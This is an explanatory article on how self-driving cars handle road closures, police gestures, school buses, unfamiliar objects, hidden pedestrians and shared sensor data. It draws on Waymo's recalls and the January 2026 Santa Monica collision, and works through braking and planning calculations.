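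The lack of collisions is only partly reassuring. The two closed-lane recalls describe 24 entries, 13 in the spring and 11 in the autumn. Even if each entry had a 12% chance of ending in a collision, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 24. Entries at the same site on the same night also aren't independent, which weakens the evidence further. The recalls don't include the number of closures Waymo's cars handled correctly, so the figures can't show whether the June update made entries rarer.

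Five cars made the same mistake in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another, and this clustering is a problem in itself. Human drivers misread closures too, but cars in a fleet share software, so many can make the same mistake. One car's mistake can also help the others avoid it if they are warned in time, which apparently did not happen here.

### Why a car might choose the closed lane

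Waymo attributed the spring incidents to its software failing to recognise the construction zone, "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. The recall report doesn't identify those hazards.

A simplified planner shows how the two causes can combine. Suppose it gives each possible path a cost and chooses the cheapest. A slow vehicle blocks the lane ahead, and braking hard in fast traffic has a cost of 10. Entering a closed lane has a cost of 50, which the planner multiplies by the probability $p$ that the lane really is closed. It therefore changes lanes when

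$$50p < 10$$

or when $p$ is below 0.2. If the software has detected only a few of the cones and puts $p$ at 0.1, changing lanes costs 5 and the car drives between the cones. It has partly recognised the closure, but not enough to outweigh a hazard it is certain about.

Raising the penalty for entering a closed lane to 200 would lower the threshold to 0.05. The car would then enter fewer closed lanes, but it would also brake hard more often for cones that don't mark a closure, such as a stack on the back of a lorry. An absolute ban on entering closed lanes would cause problems when a worker waves cars into one or when entering one is the only way to avoid a crash.

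Slowing down early is a better response to uncertainty because it makes either mistake less harmful. The June update included this measure, though a car that slows sharply on an open freeway puts the traffic behind it at risk.

The autumn incidents suggest that both causes persisted. Wilkins quotes a description of the cars as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which appears to come from Waymo's November filing. Much like the June report, that wording covers failures of both perception and planning.

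### Obeying a police officer

A person directing traffic can overrule the lights, the signs and the map. The car has to detect the person, determine whether they have authority, interpret the gesture and identify which drivers it is meant for. An officer with one arm raised may be stopping the cars in front and letting the cross traffic go, so the same pose means different things to different drivers.

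Most gesture-recognition systems first estimate the positions of the person's joints, which removes distracting details such as clothing. A second network then classifies how the joints move over time. *Traffic Control Gesture Recognition for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wiederer, Bouazizi and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset for this second step. It contains 250 sequences of actors' movements, each 16–90 seconds long, and a system has to classify the gesture at every moment. This is more realistic than classifying trimmed clips, because a car has to detect when an instruction begins and ends.

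General AI models may help with informal gestures, but early results were poor. In *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (2025), Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer tested such models on videos of gestures like "stop" and "reverse" without training them for the task. The models scored 0.14–0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.70 for a baseline that used experts' descriptions. Newer models are generally much more capable and may do better, but a robotaxi also needs the answer within a fraction of a second.

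Waymo's other recall of 19 November concerns cars that correctly stopped for an officer's hand signal but might not stay stopped, according to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026). The recall followed a collision involving a Waymo car that had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo's statement that nobody had collided or been harmed applies to the closed-lane events, not to this collision.

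The likely weakness is that the software followed the instruction only while it could see the person giving it. A human driver who has stopped for an officer stays put when a bus passes between them. A car can do the same by keeping the instruction in force until the officer waves it on or clearly leaves. If the officer leaves unseen, the car needs another way to decide when to move, or it will block the junction. Asking a remote worker is reasonable here, because the car is already stationary.

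The recall covers software older than a release dated 17 September 2026, and Waymo finished updating the affected vehicles on 6 November. This recall therefore had a remedy before Waymo filed it, unlike the recall for closed lanes.

Police can also direct traffic with their vehicles. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes the California "traffic break", in which patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back while crews clear debris or a crash ahead. The Waymo car on Highway 280 tried to pass, briefly using the shoulder before the police blocked it. Passing could have taken the car into a stretch of road that workers believed was empty, although overtaking is often a sensible response to one slow vehicle.

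The June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles specifically when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break may have no cones or roadworks signs nearby. That could explain why the update didn't prevent this incident, although Waymo has not said so.

### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. The rule applies even when the traffic light is green or the lane is empty. According to CarScoops, NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a report that a Waymo car had stopped for such a bus and then driven around it.

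Waymo traced the fault to a conflict between two existing rules. Its cars are supposed to wait for school buses, and also to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the rules came into conflict after a software release on 20 August improved how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. A car waiting for a school bus would then sometimes calculate that it was obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and would drive on to clear the way.

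The first event Waymo knows of was on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Police issued 12 citations linked to the fault between 25 September and 14 November. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November that gave staying stopped priority over clearing the way, then filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles in December. It reported no collisions and said the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus.

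That defence is weaker than it sounds because better sensors don't remove the risk that the law addresses. Drivers must stop because a child can come out from in front of the bus too late for anyone to react.

BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district listed 19 violations, at least five of them after Waymo had begun changing its software. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said at the time of the recall that the company would keep analysing its cars' performance and making fixes. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the remedy had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the correction was complete.

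The correction may still have had some effect. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the correction, and roughly 36 school weeks passed between the correction and the query. If the cars had kept passing buses at the same weekly rate, about 80% of incidents would have come after the correction. A smaller majority would be consistent with some improvement, especially if the cars were driving more miles. But the correction was supposed to stop the behaviour, and it did not stop all of it. Some of the later incidents may also have a different cause, which a change to one priority rule would not address.

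### Objects missing from the training data

A detector learns to recognise the kinds of object labelled in its training data, which may not include a mattress, a ladder or a loose cow. In *CODA* (2022), Li, Chen and colleagues tested standard detectors on 1,500 real driving scenes with unusual objects from more than 30 categories. The best detector had an average recall of only 12.8%. Recall is the share of objects that a detector finds, averaged here over looser and stricter requirements for how closely its box must fit the object.

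One remedy is to detect anything that sticks up from the road, whatever it is. In *Lost and Found*, Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) did this with a pair of cameras, which can measure distance by comparing their views. They placed items such as boxes and toys on roads and recorded more than 2,000 labelled frames. Their method could find objects 5 cm high from 20 m away with few false alarms.

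That range is barely enough for a car at 50 km/h, which needs about 19 m to stop on a dry road. At 105 km/h it needs 69 m, and an object would have to be 17 cm tall to look as large at that distance as a 5 cm object does at 20 m. Lidar beams 0.2 degrees apart are 24 cm apart at 69 m, so an object of that height could lie between two of them.

Thin objects can be hard to detect even when they are tall. A hanging chain reflects few laser pulses, and most of the space around it is clear. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 Waymo vehicles that could hit gates, chains and similar barriers across a road because they ran older software.

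A second approach uses the camera network's own uncertainty. For each pixel, the network produces a score $z_k$ for every class it has learned, such as road, car or person, and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The class probabilities for a pixel must add up to 1, even if the pixel shows a cow and "cow" isn't one of the classes. A low maximum probability is meant to reveal an unfamiliar object, but the network may instead assign a high probability to "dog" or "road".

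Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) measured how well this works in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*. One of its test sets has 100 images with animals, odd vehicles or other unfamiliar things anywhere in the scene, and the other has 327 images of obstacles on the road ahead. The table compares the low-confidence method with Mask2Anomaly, which Rai, Cermelli and colleagues presented in *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (2023). Mask2Anomaly classifies whole regions instead of single pixels and is trained partly on scenes with unrelated objects pasted in.

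| Test and measure | Low confidence | Mask2Anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar objects: average precision | 28.0 | 88.7 |
| Unfamiliar objects: false alarms | 72.1% | 14.6% |
| Obstacles on the road: average precision | 15.7 | 93.3 |
| Obstacles on the road: false alarms | 16.6% | 0.2% |

The false-alarm figure is the share of ordinary pixels that a method flags when it is sensitive enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The progress is large, but even 0.2% is a lot for a car that processes many images a second. If the road fills a quarter of a two-megapixel image, about 1,000 ordinary pixels would trigger an alarm in each frame. Software can discard alarms that don't persist from one frame to the next, but this adds a short delay. Both test sets are also small, and large objects count for more than small ones in pixel scores.

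After detecting an unfamiliar object, the car has to decide whether to brake, steer round it or drive over it, but a plastic bag and a lump of concrete may have a similar size and shape. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2016) linked road debris to more than 200,000 crashes and over 500 deaths in the United States between 2011 and 2014. Nearly 37% of the deaths followed a swerve to avoid the object. A car that can't tell how solid something is should therefore usually slow down in its lane first, and change lanes only if the next one is clear.

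Animals add movement that the software may not expect. In 2017, Volvo's technical manager in Australia, David Pickett, told the Australian Broadcasting Corporation that kangaroos confused the company's animal detection, because they seemed further away in mid-jump and closer when they landed. The system used the ground as a reference for distance. A camera at height $h$ that assumes an object is touching the ground will place it at

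$$d' = \frac{d\,h}{h - z}$$

where $d$ is its true distance and $z$ is the height of its feet above the road. With the camera 1.4 m up, a kangaroo 20 m away and 0.5 m off the ground would appear to be 31 m away. Lidar measures the distance directly and avoids this error, but predicting where the kangaroo will land is a separate problem.

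## Road users hidden behind other objects

Even a car that recognises every object in view has to allow for people it can't see. When a parked car hides a pedestrian's legs but leaves her head and shoulders visible, the occlusion is partial, and better detection software can help. If a van hides her completely, the software can't detect her, so the planner has to choose a speed that allows for the possibility that someone is behind the van.

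Pedestrian detectors miss more people when more of each person is hidden. In *Repulsion Loss* (2018), Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested a detector on CityPersons, a standard collection of street images. Its miss rate, averaged over several false-alarm settings, was 7.6% for people in nearly full view, 16.8% for people who were 10–35% hidden, and 56.9% for people who were more than 35% hidden. This is partly because a detector usually draws several overlapping boxes round each person and deletes all but the best one. If one pedestrian stands partly behind another, the software may delete the second person's box as a duplicate. Later detectors miss fewer people, but heavily hidden ones are still among the hardest to find.

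A car that saw someone before she was hidden can keep her in its estimate of the scene until it sees that she isn't there. Radar can occasionally detect people who are fully hidden. In *Seeing Around Street Corners* (2020), Scheiner, Kraus and colleagues used radar reflections off walls and parked cars to track pedestrians and cyclists out of direct view. This works only when a suitable reflecting surface is in the right place, so a planner can't rely on it.

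### A safe speed past a parked van

Let $d$ be the distance at which a person could first appear, $a$ the braking rate and $\tau$ the delay before the brakes take hold. To stop in time, the car needs $v\tau + v^2/(2a) \le d$. The highest safe speed is the positive solution of $v^2 + 2a\tau v - 2ad = 0$, which is the formula used earlier for slippery roads with $a$ in place of $\mu g$:

$$v = -a\tau + \sqrt{a^2\tau^2 + 2ad}$$

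The table uses firm braking on a dry road, $a = 7$ m/s², and compares an automated system that responds in 0.3 s with a person who takes 1 s.

| Person could first appear at | Safe speed, 0.3 s delay | Safe speed, 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 8 km/h | 3 km/h |
| 4 m | 20 km/h | 12 km/h |
| 8 m | 31 km/h | 20 km/h |
| 18 m | 50 km/h | 37 km/h |

Fast reactions help an automated car a great deal when a hidden road user appears at short range. But if the car is passing a van at 50 km/h and someone emerges from behind it 8 m ahead, the car cannot stop in time even if it brakes immediately.

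The formula assumes that the person is in the car's path as soon as she appears. Usually she has to cross a strip of road first. If she walks at 2 m/s and the car leaves a gap of 1 m beside the van, she reaches its path after half a second, in which time a car at 31 km/h covers 4.3 m. If the front of the car is less than 4.3 m away when she appears, it passes before she reaches the car's path. If it is more than 8 m away, the car can stop. The dangerous stretch is the 3.7 m in between. At 50 km/h this stretch runs from about 7 m to 18 m and is three times as long.

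### Planning for the worst case

Set-based planners turn this reasoning into a check on every planned path. An early version is *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018). In simplified form, the planner repeats these steps:

1. It works out which parts of the road and pavement its sensors can see, and treats the rest as hidden.
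2. It places a possible road user at the edge of the hidden area, with a top speed that suits a pedestrian, a cyclist or a car.
3. It computes the reachable set, all the places that road user could occupy at each moment over the next few seconds.
4. It accepts a path only if the car can follow it, or brake to a stop, without touching the reachable set.

After time $t$, a hidden pedestrian with top speed $u$ could be anywhere in a disc of radius roughly $ut$ around their starting point. A hidden car could be anywhere in a stretch of lane that grows at the top speed the planner assumes for the car.

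The planner can shrink the hidden set by remembering what it saw earlier. If $H_k$ is the set of places where someone could be hiding at step $k$, then

$$H_{k+1} = R(H_k, \Delta t) \setminus V_{k+1}$$

where $R$ expands the set by as far as anyone in it could have moved and $V_{k+1}$ is the area the sensors can now see, which the planner removes. Suppose the car saw that 20 m of a side street was empty, and half a second later a lorry blocked its view. A vehicle doing at most 50 km/h could have entered only the first 7 m. The other 13 m must still be empty, although the car can no longer see it. Gaspar Sánchez, Nyberg and colleagues developed this kind of sequential reasoning in *Foresee the Unseen* (2022).

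A planner also has to make sure that a safe choice now doesn't leave it without a safe choice later. According to *OcclusionCBF* (2026), a method called OA-MPC handles this by requiring every plan to end with a stop. If the next cycle finds nothing better, the car can carry out the rest of the old plan. Another method, APRO, represents the space that hidden road users could reach as a collection of simple geometric shapes. This reduces the exact safety check to a set of linear programs, which computers can solve quickly.

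*OcclusionCBF* separates the safety check from the planner. Any controller can propose a command, and a filter changes it if the car would otherwise no longer be able to carry out a backup manoeuvre that avoids everywhere a hidden obstacle might be. This makes the safety check easier to add to an existing driving system, including one based on a neural network. Another 2026 paper, *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, focuses on finding the most dangerous path a hidden vehicle could take.

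### Why full caution can stop traffic

On a narrow street lined with parked cars, someone could step out only 1 m ahead at almost any point. Driving 100 m at the safe speed of 8 km/h would take 46 seconds, compared with 7 seconds at 50 km/h. At a junction where hidden traffic may be approaching at 50 km/h, a car that needs 4 seconds to cross must be able to see 56 m down the road. If parked vehicles limit the view to 30 m even from the edge of the junction, a planner that always assumes the worst case will never cross.

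The usual remedy is to assume less extreme behaviour. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, sets out the kinds of assumption that safety models should include about how other road users can reasonably be expected to behave. A planner might assume that nobody walks through a wall or drives far above the speed limit. Its safety guarantee then holds only if those assumptions are true. If it assumes that pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s, a child running at 4 m/s can reach the car's path in half the time the planner allowed for.

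Planners can also account for what the car will observe later. A single fixed path has to be safe whether or not someone is behind the van, so the car slows early and stays slow. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, use a tree of plans whose branches share a first stretch and then divide according to what the car observes. If someone appears, the car brakes, and if the space is empty, it carries on. The car needs a safe response for each branch, but it doesn't have to drive the whole way as if someone had already appeared. This keeps the guarantee against collisions and removes some of the delay.

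Zhang and Fisac reached a similar result using game theory in *Safe Occlusion-Aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021). They treated the hidden road user as a pursuer trying to hit the car, and calculated the conditions from which the car could always escape after detecting it. A car that is safe against a deliberate pursuer is also safe against careless people with the same physical limits.

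### Planning with probabilities

Worst-case planners treat a parked van on an empty industrial road the same as one outside a school, whereas probabilistic planners also account for how likely someone is to step out from behind it.

Suppose that passing a van at 31 km/h instead of 20 km/h saves 1.2 seconds over 20 m, but raises the chance of hitting anyone who steps out by 20 percentage points. If the planner treats a collision as equivalent to 100,000 seconds of delay, the faster speed is worthwhile only when the chance that someone steps out is below about 1 in 16,000. The planner might choose 31 km/h on the industrial road and 20 km/h outside the school. The ratio between harm and delay is a value judgement that someone at the company has to make.

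The chance also changes as the car looks. If the planner starts with probability $p$ that someone is there, and would by now have seen her with probability $q$, then seeing nobody lowers the probability to

$$p' = \frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}$$

With $p = 10\%$ and $q = 80\%$, the new probability is 2.2%. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, uses such probabilities to plan. It compares sequences of actions by their penalties and the information they would provide, so the car may slow down now because a better view half a second later will show whether it needs to stop. *A POMDP Maneuver Planner for Occlusions in Urban Scenarios* (Hubmann, Quetschlich and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to hidden vehicles at junctions. Searching all possible futures takes a lot of computation, so practical planners consider only a sample.

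The behaviour of visible road users also gives clues about hidden ones. If an oncoming car brakes for no visible reason, its driver may be letting a pedestrian cross. In *People as Sensors* (2018), Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues showed how to use such reactions. In *Planning with Occluded Traffic Agents Using Bi-Level Variational Occlusion Models* (2023), Christianos, Karkus and colleagues trained a network to predict where hidden road users were likely to be and then how they might move. Its predictions improved planning in critical scenes from nuScenes recordings.

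*Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) takes a middle course by restricting the car's actions so that the probability of danger from hidden road users stays within a chosen limit.

All of these methods need good estimates of very small probabilities. To show with 95% confidence that people step out from behind vans less than once in 100,000 passes, a company would need about 300,000 passes in which nobody did. Robotaxi fleets can record that many across a whole city, but probably not on one street at 8:30 on a school morning, the kind of situation where the estimate matters most.

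### Moving to see more

A car can creep forward at a junction until its sensors have a view past the obstruction. A roof sensor may sit two metres behind the front bumper, so the car's nose is in the road before the sensor has that view. In simulations for *Deadlock-Free Planner for Occluded Intersections Using Estimated Visibility of Hidden Vehicles* (2021), Narksri, Takeuchi and colleagues found that moving the sensors from the roof to the front raised the car's lowest speed while crossing by 1.8 m/s at a junction with poor visibility and by 1.5 m/s at one with good visibility.

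The planner estimated whether a hidden driver could see the automated car. It assumed that approaching drivers adjust to what they can see, as drivers did in real recordings. It crossed junctions where a simpler planner stayed stuck indefinitely. But an inattentive driver may not react to the front of the car edging out.

Beside a parked van, moving sideways helps for a less obvious reason. Suppose a sensor is a distance $c$ to the side of the van and a distance $L$ before its far corner. At a point $e$ beyond that corner, it can see in behind the line of the van's side to a depth of

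$$w = \frac{e\,c}{L}$$

With $c = 1.5$ m, $L = 8$ m and $e = 1$ m, the depth is 19 cm, so a child there stays hidden until she is almost in the road. Moving the car out another metre increases the depth to only 31 cm, which reveals a child running at 3 m/s about 0.04 s earlier. It also gives her an extra metre to cross, which takes 0.33 s, so most of the benefit comes from the extra space.

### How well the planners have done in tests

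Planners that reason about hidden road users do better in published results, though nearly all of these results come from simulation. The planner in *Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Yu, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson, 2019) reduced the collision rate by a factor of 4.8 compared with a baseline planner, on junctions taken from real maps, and made the ride more comfortable. *From Shadows to Safety* (Moller, Schwarzmeier and Betz, 2025) combines memory of hidden areas with several types of imagined road user, and reports a better balance between safety and traffic flow. Moller and colleagues say their approach still needs testing on real roads. Nyberg and colleagues demonstrated their guarantee in one difficult simulated scene.

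These results don't show which approach is best. The more often someone steps out in a simulation, the more it favours slower planners over faster ones. A fair comparison would run every planner on the same streets, with hidden people stepping out at a realistic rate, and report both collisions and delay. It would also have to include people who break the planners' assumptions, because a planner's guarantee can fail only when its assumptions are broken.

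### The Santa Monica collision

On Friday 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the first official account, says that she ran across the street towards the school from behind a double-parked SUV. It also mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

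*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), published on 3 March by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates accidents, gives a more detailed account. The Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school. It turned left onto 24th Street and headed north. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for the same stop sign. The girl got out of the right rear door of the fifth, went round the front of it, and crossed quickly behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV, that had stopped ahead. The NTSB describes the Suburban as waiting in the queue and does not call it double-parked.

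The road was dry and the weather clear. The Waymo car was doing 17 mph (27 km/h) when it braked, and it struck her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need to go to hospital. A Waymo remote worker in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road, where it waited for the police. Police told reporters that she had crossed away from the crosswalk and crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). A copy of Waymo's crash report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) lists the car as within its operating limits.

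Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before hitting her. Using its own model, Waymo estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). The company said the difference demonstrated its system's "material safety benefit".

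Braking over a given distance removes a fixed amount from the square of the speed, so a car that brakes from 17 to 6 mph could have stopped in the same distance from roughly $\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2}$, or 15.9 mph. The speed limit where the girl crossed was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) earlier. If the car had still been going 15 mph when she appeared at the same distance, it would probably have stopped in time.

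Waymo's claim about the human driver can be checked in the same way. If car and human brake equally hard, at 7 m/s², the difference between hitting her at 6 mph and at 14 mph corresponds to a human delay about 0.3 s longer. Assuming a delay of 0.3 s for the car, the girl appeared about 5.9 m ahead and the human took 0.6 s. These figures give the following outcomes:

| Speed when she appeared | Automated car | Attentive human |
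|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits at 6 mph | Hits at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops | Hits at about 10 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops | Stops |

A delay of 0.6 s is quick for a person, so Waymo doesn't seem to have compared its car with a human who reacts slowly. But a human driving more slowly would have done better than the Waymo car did. The more important question is what speed a careful driver would have chosen outside a school at drop-off time.

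This is the main objection of Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety. He argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a child appearing between vehicles at school drop-off is an ordinary event that a careful driver prepares for before seeing anyone. He also told Axios in *Robot vs. human* (2026) that such a driver might have taken another route. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, asked Waymo to release video showing what the girl was doing before she emerged.

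Waymo's defenders point out that many humans drive faster near schools. Riggs, a University of San Francisco researcher, says in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo cars keep to the speed limit and that a faster car would have done much more harm. The NTSB's figures partly support this, because the car was traveling 8 mph below the limit. They don't show whether it had slowed down because of the children and the queue or was still accelerating after its turn. Waymo's internal records should show which explanation is right.

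NHTSA opened its investigation, PE26001, on 28 January. The investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA is examining whether the car was appropriately cautious given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians, as well as speed limits and what the car did after the collision. In its information request, NHTSA asked how Waymo maps school zones and sets speeds in them, how often its cars pass through them, and how the cars recognise children and groups of children. Waymo has replied, but its answers are blank in the public copy. In September 2026 the NTSB still listed every aspect of the crash as under investigation and had not named a probable cause.

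One possible remedy is to change the cars' operating limits. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that school districts in Atlanta and Austin had already asked Waymo not to offer rides during pickup and drop-off hours because its cars had passed stopped school buses. Slowing down near schools at those hours would be a smaller change, and based on the figures above, a reduction of 2 mph might have been enough.

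### The attentive-driver benchmark

Waymo's comparison comes from a model called NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. It represents a driver who is never drunk, tired or distracted, and Waymo (2022) acknowledges that no such human driver exists.

The model has to decide when the driver's response begins. In a laboratory, a light comes on and the clock starts, but traffic rarely provides such a clear signal. The model therefore starts the clock at the first surprising evidence of a conflict, an idea that *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, describe the response time as a straight line fitted to human data:

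$$T = b + m\,(t_{\text{end}} - t_{\text{start}})$$

Here $t_{\text{start}}$ is when the surprising event begins and $t_{\text{end}}$ is when it is complete, so people respond faster to sudden events than to ones that develop slowly. Lowering $b$ makes the imagined driver respond faster, which makes the test harder. Waymo uses a lower $b$ for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles.

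The model then simulates braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result. This gives it an advantage over a real driver, who has to choose without knowing the outcome. Waymo requires its system to have no more collisions than the model within each group of scenarios, and no more collisions likely to cause serious injury. A collision with a pedestrian counts as likely to cause serious injury if the chance of such an injury is at least 1.5% for a child or 10% for anyone else.

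In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo applied the benchmark to 16 conflicts from reconstructed fatal crashes. The Waymo system removed 93% of the risk of serious injury, compared with 84% for the imagined human driver, and did better in every case. The sample is small and Waymo tested its own product, but the result is still good evidence that its cars respond well once a conflict has begun.

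The benchmark provides very little evidence about whether the conflict should have begun. Scanlon and colleagues distinguish between staying out of a conflict and avoiding a collision once in one, and their study covers only the second. In the Santa Monica case, the comparison assumes that the human driver would also have been traveling at the car's speed of 17 mph. If the car had approached at 25 mph, the comparison would have used that speed for the human too, and the system could still have performed better.

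In June 2026, Waymo introduced Reference Driver (ReD), a model developed with Delft University of Technology that could address this problem (Waymo, 2026). Waymo says ReD can represent how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids conflicts. The model chooses actions that reduce expected surprise, and both unsafe margins and missing information can change which action it chooses.

The evidence for ReD so far comes from situations without a hidden pedestrian. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) compared the model with data on human drivers facing a car braking ahead, an oncoming car crossing into their lane, and a car failing to give way at a junction. The researchers expected the search for information to play little part in these tests. Waymo's announcement does not apply ReD to the Santa Monica collision.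 Doing so would usefully test both the model and the car, as long as independent researchers first checked how real drivers behave outside schools.

### Sharing what other sensors see

A school surveillance camera had the street in Santa Monica in view, and investigators used its video. A warning from a camera like that might have alerted the car to the girl before she reached the gap between the vehicles. In cooperative perception, vehicles share sensor data with each other or with roadside units, so that one can use another's view.

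Vehicles can share three kinds of data. Raw lidar points contain the most information, but a sensor that records 1.3 million points a second at 16 bytes each produces about 170 Mbit/s, far more than the radio channels for direct messages between vehicles can usually carry. A list of detected objects needs only a few hundred kilobits a second, but it leaves out faint evidence that two vehicles might have combined into a detection. Features, the compressed intermediate results of a neural network, are a compromise between detail and data volume, but both vehicles need compatible networks to share them. A European standard from 2023 defines a message for sharing detected objects. The basic messages that connected cars already send give only the sender's position, so they would not reveal a hidden child.

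The receiving car has to convert the data it receives to its own point of view, which requires accurate positions, directions and times. An error of 0.2 degrees in the sender's direction shifts the reported position of an object 50 m away by 17 cm. After a delay of a tenth of a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h is 1.4 m from its reported position. Software can correct for a known delay by projecting the object forward, but this works better for a car at a steady speed than for a child who has just started to run.

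Xu, Xiang and colleagues measured the effect of these errors in *V2X-ViT* (2022), using simulated scenes where vehicles and roadside units shared lidar data. They added typical errors of 0.2 m in position and 0.2 degrees in direction, plus a delay of 0.1 s. The scores are average precision for vehicles at 70% overlap.

| What the car uses | Perfect data | With errors and delay |
|---|---|---|
| Its own lidar only | 40.2 | 40.2 |
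| Shared object lists | 62.0 | 30.7 |
| Shared raw points | 71.0 | 38.4 |
| Shared features (V2X-ViT) | 71.2 | 61.4 |

Every kind of sharing helped a lot with perfect data, but with realistic errors two kinds did worse than not sharing at all. V2X-ViT kept most of its gain because the network had learned to allow for errors and delay. The 70% test is strict, since a correctly sized box for a 1.8 m wide car fails if it is 32 cm too far to one side. A planner that only needs a warning that someone is behind the van could tolerate more error.

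Real recordings show a similar pattern. For *V2V4Real* (2023), Xu, Xia and colleagues drove two cars with lidar together over 410 km of road. When a detection had to overlap the true bounding box by at least 50% to count as correct, average precision was 39.8 for one car alone and 66.5 with the best method of sharing data between the cars. A delay of 0.1 s in sharing reduced that method's score to 58.6.

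One simulation suggests that better detection leads to safer driving. In *Coopernaut* (2022), Cui, Qiu and colleagues trained a driving system on situations such as overtaking and turning left with a blocked view. Sharing lidar features improved its average success rate by 40% over systems that used only their own sensors. There is much less evidence about hidden pedestrians, because the two detection tests above scored only vehicles, which are larger and easier to find.

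The main practical obstacle is that few vehicles can share what they see. If a share $s$ of vehicles have the equipment and $n$ vehicles have a view of the hidden person, the chance that at least one can send a warning is

$$1 - (1-s)^n$$

If three vehicles are in a position to see a hidden road user, the chance that at least one has the equipment to share what it detects is 27% when one vehicle in ten is equipped and 88% when half are. Roadside units avoid this problem where they are installed, so schools and blind junctions are sensible places to install them first.

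Until most vehicles can share data, a car can't treat a lack of messages as evidence that nobody is there. Nearby vehicles may have no equipment to send them, or their own view may be blocked. A message is more useful if it also reports which areas the sender has checked and found empty, because a set-based planner can rule out hidden road users there and drive past faster. But a false report that an area is empty is more dangerous than no message, so the car needs good reason to trust the sender.

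## Pedestrians and cyclists whose movements are hard to predict

Even when a car has a pedestrian in full view, it has to predict where she will be in a few seconds. At 50 km/h on a dry road, the car needs about 1.4 seconds' warning to stop, but someone walking along the pavement 1 m from its path can turn and enter it within 0.7 seconds. If the car waits for her to turn, it may brake too late, but if it braked for everyone near a kerb, it would barely move through a city centre.

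### Why people on foot are hard to forecast

A pedestrian can stop or turn within a single step, so where she will be in three seconds depends mostly on what she decides and is hard to predict from her current speed and direction. At 1.4 m/s, she could be anywhere within about 4 m of her current position.

Pedestrians waiting to cross compare the gap in traffic with the time they need, which is 5 seconds for a road 7 m wide. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of how people cross in front of automated trucks, lists many factors that affect which gaps people accept, including age, luggage, group size, waiting time, the number of lanes and the light. A car's sensors can measure some of these factors, but not personal circumstances such as how late someone is for work.

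The speed of an approaching car can also mislead people. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) notes that some studies find people more willing to cross in front of a faster car than a slower one when both are the same number of seconds away. This is likely because people judge partly by distance, and the faster car is farther away. A car 5 seconds away is at a distance of 42 m if it is travelling at 30 km/h and 83 m at 60 km/h.

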